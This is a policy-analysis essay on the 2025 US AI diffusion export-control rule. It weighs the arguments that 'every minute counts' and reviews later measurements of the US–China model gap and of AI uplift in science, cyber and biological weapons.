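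The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI resembles earlier technologies. Steam engines and electric motors could not design their successors, but Anthropic was forecasting a system that could do scientific research, presumably including research on AI. If Anthropic is right, a small lead could grow quickly. Ding's cases can't settle this, because no technology in them could do research by itself. But because of those cases, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the first inventor will keep its advantage this time.

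China also may not have been in the race that officials had in mind. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, found little public evidence that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models and wide adoption. It notes that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year, compared with Alibaba's $53 billion over three, and concludes that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only computing power and AGI mattered.

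This weakens the case for haste, but less than it may seem. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and a government that isn't racing today could start once it saw another country succeed. The lead that the official cited was also a comparison of models, which did not depend on what Beijing thought of them.

Other analysts think both contests are real. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including one to innovate and one to shape the global AI ecosystem. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes a sprint to build the most advanced systems alongside a marathon to accumulate benefits, net of the harm from accidents and misuse. If they are right, the case for the diffusion rule depends on how much the United States would have given up in the long contest to improve its chances in the short one.

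### A short lead that was also growing

CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) gives the best reason to think a lead could last. The country with the most computing power can train the strongest models, serve them to the most users, and run the most experiments, which lead to better methods. Each advantage helps produce the others, in a cycle CNAS calls "self-reinforcing." CNAS expects the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen if technical trends hold and chip controls increasingly hinder China.

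This fits awkwardly with the claim that every minute counted. If the gap was set to widen, delay favored the United States, and the older controls on China deserve the credit. Anthropic's evidence has the same problem. The company cited an Epoch AI analysis in which American labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021 and Chinese labs threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by two thirds every year, even without the diffusion rule.

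A defender could answer that the lead was safe against what Chinese labs could buy legally but vulnerable to leaks. CNAS feared that the lead "may be short-lived" because of smuggling, American electricity shortages, and the ambitions of countries with plenty of energy and money. In that case, the urgency depends on how large the leaks were.

Some of Anthropic's smuggling examples are weak evidence of this. One operation sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company for $12 million. That is about $230 a chip, when an H100 cost around $25,000, so these can't have been top AI chips. In another case, a woman hid processors in a fake baby bump, but they were ordinary Intel desktop processors, according to the headline Anthropic cites. A fraud case in Singapore is much more relevant, because it concerned $390 million of servers that Anthropic says allegedly carried Nvidia chips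 to DeepSeek. At H100 prices, that would be at most 15,600 chips. A cluster of that size could do serious AI work, and worldwide licensing might have exposed the scheme. The case supports licensing more than it supports limiting how many chips a vetted Polish company could own.

### Is the location of computing power hard to change?

Anthropic supplied figures for Sullivan's comparison of AI infrastructure with chips and batteries. The American share of world chip production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and Chinese firms now have 80% of the capacity to make lithium-ion batteries. Anthropic thought that, without suitable policies, the United States could come to depend on foreign data centres within three to five years.

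Counting from April 2025, offshoring would come between 2028 and 2030, after Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive. By that timetable, it would be too late to determine who built powerful AI first. It would still affect who ran the systems afterwards, which matters more in a long contest than in a short one.

Data centres also leave Washington with more leverage than factories do, because AI chips go out of date quickly. Anthropic cited an estimate that by 2027 countries using older chips could face training costs ten times those of countries with current ones. It presented this as an advantage over China, but the same would happen to any foreign data centre that stopped buying new chips. An operator in Malaysia would need new American chips every few years, and each time the United States could refuse to sell them. A battery factory in China does not need regular permission from Washington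 to stay competitive. The buildings, power connections and trained staff would remain abroad, and they are valuable, but they are no use for frontier training without new chips.

In *Diffusion Confusion*, an essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional the week the rule was released, Dean Ball doubted that large-scale offshoring was happening at all. He accepted that powerful AI seemed close and understood the wish to control computing power for a few years. But he wrote that most computing power was already in the United States and that "very few" countries were trying to get hundreds of thousands of H100s. He thought the government was using a lot of political capital to achieve something that would probably have happened anyway.

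Four months later, an agreement between the United Arab Emirates and the Trump administration made that look less certain. According to CNAS, the May 2025 agreement included plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. One year's imports would be ten times what the diffusion rule would have let ordinary buyers in the whole country license over three years, and the gap is wider because newer chips are more powerful than H100s. The details and security measures were still under discussion when CNAS wrote, but the planned campus is the sort of project that officials had feared.

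But the rule added least in the Gulf, where the largest plans were, because buyers there already needed licences under the older controls. Washington could have refused them without a diffusion rule, and chose to agree instead.

### Would lost markets return?

The chip industry argued that the rule itself could cause irreversible harm. Fox Business quoted Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, as saying that the rule "threatens to squander America's hard-won technological advantage" and would do nothing for security, since it covered technology already available in gaming PCs. The week before, Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry (ITI) Council, a trade association, had written to Raimondo to warn that competitors would be eager to meet the demand that American companies could no longer serve. If the United States lost its advantage, he wrote, it would be "difficult,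 if not impossible, to regain".

Customers who switch away from American chips because of the rule may not switch back if it is repealed, because they will have written software for the new chips and trained engineers to use them. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) makes a similar argument about the roughly 150 countries in the middle group, predicting that they would start building computing systems without American technology. CNAS, which supports keeping frontier training in the United States, also thought that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains.

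Ball's essay gives a historical example. In the late 18th century, Britain banned exports of textile machinery and forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, a former textile apprentice, went to America anyway, and Francis Cabot Lowell visited British factories and memorised their machines. Within a few decades, American manufacturers equalled British output and were selling machinery to countries that couldn't easily buy it from Britain.

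The comparison works better for AI methods than for chips. Researchers can memorise a training technique and take it abroad, but nobody can rebuild a modern chip factory from memory after a few visits. It also took the Americans decades to catch up. If Anthropic was right about 2027, losses that took decades would come long after the contest was over, and a government might accept them. If the contest lasts 20 years, those losses could determine who wins. The weight Nvidia's warning deserves therefore depends on when powerful AI arrives, which Nvidia did not discuss in its statement.

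The main reply to the industry is that China had too few chips to take these markets. Rhodium Group argued that American rules were pushing Chinese chip designers away from Taiwan's TSMC and towards SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and that domestic orders would overwhelm SMIC and leave little for export. Huawei was building data centres abroad, especially in the Middle East and North Africa, but none had the hardware to run AI applications. Its AI chips also depended on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, which the United States had restricted in December 2024. Anthropic calculated that Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, though buyers with cheap electricity, such as those in the Gulf, might not mind much.

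Rhodium was less confident than American officials that the shortage would last. SMIC could make fairly advanced chips with older equipment, and engineers from Dutch and Japanese suppliers were still allowed to service it. The firm cited a *Financial Times* report that SMIC had raised the yield on Huawei's AI chips, the share that are usable, from 20% to 40% in a year. About two months later, Anthropic wrote that the yield on one of these chips had stayed at 20% since 2020. The two claims can't both be right about the same production line, and how long China would go without chips to export depends partly on which one is.

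So there was a window until China could supply other countries with AI chips. Rhodium thinks the rule's drafters had it in mind and wanted to tie other countries to American systems and standards before a Chinese alternative existed. Nvidia and the ITI Council could draw the opposite lesson. The drafters would impose conditions on customers who have no alternative, whereas the companies would sell them as much as possible so that they never want to leave. A shortage of Chinese chips makes it safer to impose conditions today, but it doesn't show that customers will tolerate them once they have a choice.

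The figures on Chinese supply come from early 2025, so they are the right ones for judging the decision to issue the rule, but they don't establish how many AI chips China exported in 2026. Rhodium suggested watching for a sharp rise in Chinese investment in foreign data centres, especially in Tier 2 countries. The Commerce Department's early 2026 draft on very large foreign projects suggests the department expected strong demand for American hardware. That doesn't refute the industry's warning, because the diffusion rule never restricted anyone and so never gave a customer a reason to leave.

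A shortage of chips also does little to stop Chinese software from spreading, because a company in Brazil can download a DeepSeek model and run it on Nvidia chips. Rhodium thought this had already undermined the assumption that American models would be the world's default. Harithas adds that the diffusion rule gave developers in Tier 2 countries a reason to publish their models, because it did not restrict open weights. He expected a slow drift away from American influence more than open rebellion.

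### Could the rule work in time, and was it worth the risk?

Rhodium judged in early 2025 that the next two to three years of spending on large American data centres and their power supply was "largely baked in". Companies had already chosen sites and ordered equipment. A rule that took effect in May 2025 could therefore do little to change where the main American clusters of 2026 and 2027 would be built, and those clusters mattered most if powerful AI was coming in 2027.

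According to Rhodium, defenders of the rule conceded to critics that its limits on where American companies could put their chips would have little immediate effect, because they matched where the computing power already was. The defenders wanted the limits to steer what companies built later. This is a sensible aim, but a rule that mostly affects later construction doesn't need to come out in the last week of an administration.

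Anthropic's stronger reply was that AI chips and electrical grid components were too scarce for the country to build fully at home and abroad at the same time. If so, every chip that went to Malaysia was one fewer for a data centre in Texas, and a cap could bring computing power home almost at once. But a shortage also meant that American companies were already bidding for every chip they could get. Most of the chips would have stayed in the country anyway, unless foreign subsidies were drawing those companies abroad, as Anthropic feared.

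One can state the choice between acting and waiting as a rough inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the next few years are decisive, *L* the loss to the United States if it falls behind in them, and *r* the share of that expected loss that a rule issued now would prevent and a rule issued a year later would not. Let *C* be the extra cost of acting now, such as damage to alliances, lost sales and mistakes that consultation would have caught. Acting now is better if:

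*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that losing (*L*) would be 100 times as bad as the cost of a hasty rule (*C*), and that there is a 10% chance (*p*) that the period is decisive. Acting now is then worthwhile if *r* is above 10%. Since *L* could be enormous, the argument can hold even if superhuman AI is unlikely. But *r* has to be reasonably large, and it may have been only a few percent if the main clusters of the next two years were already going to the United States and older controls already covered China and the Gulf. Officials talked a lot about *p* and *L* but very little about *r* or *C*.

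They could also argue that *C* was small because a government can undo a bad rule. In one sense that is true, since GAO found that Commerce had announced the end of enforcement by press release. But repeal doesn't erase what other governments have learned. CNAS wrote, when it believed the rule was already gone, that the rule had sent "a clear signal" that the United States was willing and able to control access to computing power. A government that saw that signal may look for other suppliers even if the caps never bind.

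### "Every minute counts", with 120 days to comply

If every minute counted, it is strange that companies had 120 days to comply, and a year for some of the security conditions. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the rule put new global requirements on "a rapidly developing industry that is central to innovation", so it determined that a delay would best serve American technological leadership. On the press call, the industry's speed had been given as a reason to hurry. The delay let companies learn the rule and comment on it before they had to obey it.

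These reasons are not strictly contradictory. A worldwide licensing system that started overnight would have stopped lawful shipments while companies worked out which certificates they needed, and it might have hurt American chipmakers more than China. An official could want the rule as soon as possible and still think that May was the earliest practical date. But once officials accept a four-month delay to make the rule workable, they need to explain why a few more months for consultation would have been too long.

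The delay also invited the stockpiling that an official had warned about on the press call. Anthropic wrote in April that Chinese firms were stockpiling aggressively ahead of the May deadline. Rhodium describes an earlier example, in which Huawei built up a supply of high-bandwidth memory after news outlets reported on planned controls six months before they arrived. Anthropic also reports that Chinese firms ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth $16 billion, in the weeks before the Trump administration restricted them. The H20 was a weaker chip that companies could legally sell to China. Chinese buyers had no such open route to the chips that the diffusion rule covered, so the rush before the May deadline was probably smaller, though still a predictable result of announcing the rule before it took effect.

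The ITI Council had asked for a proposed rule instead of an interim final one. The National Foreign Trade Council, another business group, complained to Export Compliance Daily that the rule seemed to have been made outside standard procedures.

Skipping advance comment added no protection during the first four months, because companies did not have to comply in either case. A proposed rule would have taken effect only if the Trump administration issued a final version, whereas an interim final rule would bind exporters on 15 May unless the new administration stopped it. Issuing an interim final rule therefore makes more sense as a way to set the default for a successor than as a way to save time.

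That may have been a reasonable goal. New administrations take months to fill senior jobs, and a proposal could have sat unfinished for a year. But the rule's limits ran to the end of 2027, and the next administration would have to do nearly all the licensing, vetting and negotiating with other governments. If the coming three years were decisive, its cooperation was essential. Yet officials on the press call would not say whether they had spoken to it about the rule. Anthropic recognized the risk and urged the new administration to keep the deadlines even if it wanted to rewrite the text. Two weeks later, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule.

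Rhodium describes a general dilemma in controlling AI. The technology can change within three months, so slow controls may be useless, but governments that worry about being slow are tempted to adopt ever blunter ones.

### If the decisive period is long, or never ends

If powerful AI takes ten years instead of two, a four-month delay for consultation matters much less, because four months is about 3% of a ten-year wait but over a fifth of an 18-month one. Mistakes do more harm, because customers have years to find other suppliers and China has years to improve its factories. A longer timeline also strengthens Nvidia's objection and CNAS's recommendation to keep the most advanced training in the United States and close allies while exporting plenty of computing power just below that level.

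Some reasons to act early remain even over a longer period. Habits and infrastructure last, and it is easier to write security standards into data centres before companies build them. Rhodium notes that Chinese telecoms firms had already swept world markets for 5G networks by the time Washington objected. But these reasons support standards and agreements that other countries would accept for a decade, and it is hard to imagine Poland or India accepting fixed national caps for that long.

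Controls also weaken over time, even if nobody changes them. CNAS cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, if a model required all 320,000 H100 equivalents that the rule would have allowed a trusted operator in 2027, a cluster of about 14,000 could train an equally capable model in the same time three years later. That is well within one country's ordinary cap of 50,000. After five years it would take about 1,800, roughly what a single buyer could order in a year without a licence. The trend may not continue, but if it does, a rule meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to become stricter every year.

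Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, builds an economic model of this process, in which more actors find it worthwhile to acquire a capability as its cost falls. He concludes that export controls provide a limited window and may not contain a capability permanently. The window lasts longer if enforcement costs rise slowly as more actors need watching. Under worldwide licensing, those costs may rise quickly, since BIS has to check another certificate or application for every new buyer.

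The argument for acting at once is weaker if the critical period has no clear end. Officials named no event that would close the window, so the same argument could be made every year. Someone could still say in 2028 that the lead was short, better AI was near and every minute counted, and there would be no way to tell from the argument whether the emergency had passed. A government that wanted to avoid permanent emergency rules would have to say in advance what would end them, such as a date, a loss of the lead, or a test showing that the feared capabilities had arrived without giving anyone a lasting advantage. BIS scheduled annual reviews of the country caps but published no such condition with them.

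Sytsma suggests using the time to protect the things needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because they may stay scarce after the models spread. For biological weapons, that might mean checking who orders dangerous genetic sequences. This would be useful whether the United States was ahead of China by six months, by 18 months, or not at all.

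## How have the officials' predictions fared since January 2025?

In January 2025, officials claimed that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, that AI would soon outdo people in the sciences, and that more capable models would make weapons easier to build. The officials didn't say what would prove any of these claims wrong, so checking them now requires first setting a standard for each.

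### DeepSeek R1

To test the official's estimate that American models led by six to 18 months, the obvious method is to take the best Chinese model and find when an American model first performed as well. The estimate was wrong if that happened less than six months or more than 18 months earlier.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS issued the rule. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach with o1 in September 2024. CNAS notes that R1 performed about as well as o1 and came out a little more than four months later, which would make the American lead shorter than the official's lowest figure.

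That comparison probably makes DeepSeek look closer to OpenAI than it was. OpenAI's September release was a preview of o1, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an essay based on a coding benchmark, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up. OpenAI also had a better model, o3, the successor to o1. Epoch AI dates o3 to 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, but customers could not use it until 16 April 2025.

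Investors were alarmed mostly by the low cost. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for $6 million when American companies were spending tens of millions, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The $6 million was DeepSeek's estimate for the final training run of V3, the model it turned into R1, and excluded earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth as many as GPT-4 and a thirtieth of the diffusion rule's threshold.

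So a company could get close to the best released model while staying far below the level at which BIS thought models became dangerous. DeepSeek also published the weights and a detailed account of its training, so others could use its method.

R1 did not show that computing power had stopped mattering. Rhodium Group expected other leading developers to adopt DeepSeek's methods and build bigger models with them, and DeepSeek called its limited access to chips a significant impediment. Many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on o1's answers, a technique called distillation. If so, R1 was cheap partly because it built on OpenAI's earlier work.

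### Later measurements

The measurement closest in time to the official's remark comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyberattack tasks. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the open-weight models of January to September 2025 six to ten months behind the best closed ones, which is within the official's range but near the low end.

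AISI compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In practice the two gaps were close, because the best open models were Chinese and the best Chinese models were mostly open. The main estimates since then are:

| Published | Source | Model tested | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day, January to May | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
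| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, maths | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Cyber, software, science, maths | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This lenient test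 gives an average lag of four months. The lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

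The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, estimated the longest lag in the table. CAISI (2026) assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

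On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI's tests included some that developers could not have trained their models on, such as a private one in which models rewrite programs in another language. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on that test and DeepSeek's model scored 44%. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, and a Chinese lag makes those controls look more effective, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

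Another essay, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself.

The gap briefly seemed to have closed in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with earlier estimates of a six-to-12-month gap, which had comforted American policymakers. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) recounts a later Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven models were asked to build an online coffee shop.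 Most produced a fully working site, so the test mainly compared their prices, which were $11.91 for K3 and $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

The difference reappeared on harder tasks. The British and American institutes tested K3 together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a benchmark of real browser vulnerabilities, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases and K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks advanced cyber requests, so K3 would have had few such answers to learn from. Moonshot's use of Claude remains an allegation, made by the White House science adviser Michael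 Kratsios.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese models at 6% of benchmark performance in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). This percentage doesn't convert into months, because it shrinks as the best models near full marks, even if the Chinese models are as far behind in time as before.

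By late November the trend may have turned again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a projection that the lag could grow to nine months.

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. The official's lower figure was about right, or slightly high, and none of the measurements is close to 18 months. The lead did not disappear, as "every minute counts" might have suggested it would, and it did not become decisive. David Sacks, who later served as President Trump's AI czar, made the same argument as the Biden official, with nearly the same numbers. 80,000 Hours quotes him as arguing that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts".

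### Released models and what developers can build

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. A developer may finish a model months before releasing it, so the gap between the companies themselves can be different:

gap between developers = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If released Chinese models are six months behind American ones, and American companies hold a finished model for four months before releasing it while Chinese companies hold theirs for one, then Chinese developers are nine months behind. Such delays do happen, as OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it, but outsiders rarely know how long they are, and Chinese companies may also hold models back.

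ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are now about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Following closely lets them train on American models' answers, copy methods that others have already shown to work, and buy the same training materials more cheaply.

This could explain why the American lead is so short despite the country's advantage in chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, which would seem enough for a lead of more than half a year if China had to discover everything for itself.

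The relevant gap depends on the kind of window officials had in mind. If they feared that a company would build an AI that speeds up its own research, the gap between developers matters, because the company would not need to release anything. The gap between released models matters more for winning customers abroad. The official did not say which gap the estimates of six to 18 months measured, and that range is wide enough to include almost any answer.

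### Has AI outdone people in the sciences?

Sullivan relayed a forecast that AI would soon exceed human capabilities in fields from physics to electrical engineering. This could mean that AI would answer questions better than specialists, or that it would do their work. The first is much easier to test, and in some areas it had already happened. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models reached the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and the best have since exceeded it by up to 60%.

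By mid-2026 the best models were close to the maximum score on some standard tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 95.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 100% on a set of advanced high-school maths problems. Neither result can show that a model is better than a specialist, because GPQA Diamond includes only questions that both of the experts who checked them got right, and the maths problems were written for gifted teenagers rather than professional mathematicians. The best model scored 83% on harder, Olympiad-level science problems. CAISI's science tests don't cover electrical engineering.

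Evidence on complete tasks is more mixed. The institutes estimate that one simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest publicly available models complete it alone in six or seven tries out of ten, although nobody is defending the network. In CAISI's programming test, even the best model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, produced software that failed about a fifth of the hidden checks.

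Laboratory work has been harder for AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave beginners access to the leading models in a real laboratory. When the beginners tried to assemble pieces of DNA, the models frequently gave them the wrong sequences and reagents. Beginners with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource.

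Those models date from the summer of 2025, and such weaknesses may not last. Epoch AI found that scores on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Anthropic had expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. By that forecast, the period in which Sullivan's stronger claim could come true has only just begun.

### Has AI made weapons easier to build?

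BIS wrote in its January 2025 press release that advanced models would enable chemical and biological weapons, and a leaked earlier draft of the rule had predicted danger from models trained on 10^26 operations. The most direct test of the biological weapons prediction is to give some beginners the latest models, withhold them from others, and compare how far each group gets. Hong and colleagues ran this test with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience.

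The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters turned off. Participants worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written protocol, and the virus was not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

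Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is consistent with AI having no effect and also with fairly large effects in either direction.

Other results lean slightly towards AI helping. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They devised this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

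The low completion rate is the trial's biggest limitation. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. At the actual rate, a trial of this size would have failed to detect a doubling of the odds of success almost two times out of three. The experiment was easier than real life in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps. But a determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks and use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

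The trial isn't a clean test of BIS's claim either. Participants could use GPT-5 in the last two weeks, but Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold at which BIS thought the danger would begin. xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26, was well above the threshold but wasn't in the trial.

Epoch AI's figures also show that the threshold sorted models poorly by ability. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147.4, though Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute. Six months after Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a ninetieth of Grok 4's total. The differences in score are within the margin of error.

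Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 that August. Participants in the trial could use both models. These precautions do not conflict with the trial's result, because the companies took them without claiming to have proved that the danger exists.

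By contrast, BIS's prediction about cyberattacks, one of the dangers listed in the preamble, has done well. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the institutes judged that even Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. It completed the 20-hour simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

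K3 also helped with these attacks without refusing. A developer can watch for misuse and ban users while its model is closed, but not once it publishes the weights. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models, currently a few months, as the time defenders have to prepare. This window differs from the one the officials described because a new one opens with each advance in closed models.

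### A rule that never applied

None of this shows whether the diffusion rule would have worked, because BIS never enforced it. CNAS notes that Washington tightened other chip controls again in 2025. BIS then changed its review policy for some sales to China in January 2026 and restricted renting chips to Chinese companies that November. The lag in any given month reflects the controls in force while developers were training their models, along with smuggling, better methods and luck.

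We also can't observe what would have happened if BIS had enforced the rule, and what did happen fits both sides' accounts. A supporter could note that the lag on cyber tasks shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the rule was not enforced. A critic could reply that the United States kept its lead without it.

Kratsios's other allegation, that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the export controls, is equally ambiguous. Worldwide licensing might have helped BIS trace those chips. But Chinese companies were already barred from buying them, so the problem may have been weak enforcement, which another rule would not have fixed.

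The rule would not have stopped distillation, because it left people free to use models over the internet. Its conditions on rented chips would also not have applied to most of the leading Chinese models of late 2025 and early 2026, since Epoch AI estimates that most of them were trained with between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations, around a twentieth of the threshold.

BIS's November 2026 restriction is much stricter about rented chips and might provide better evidence. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. But American developers were strengthening their defences against distillation at about the same time. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the restriction or these defences caused it.
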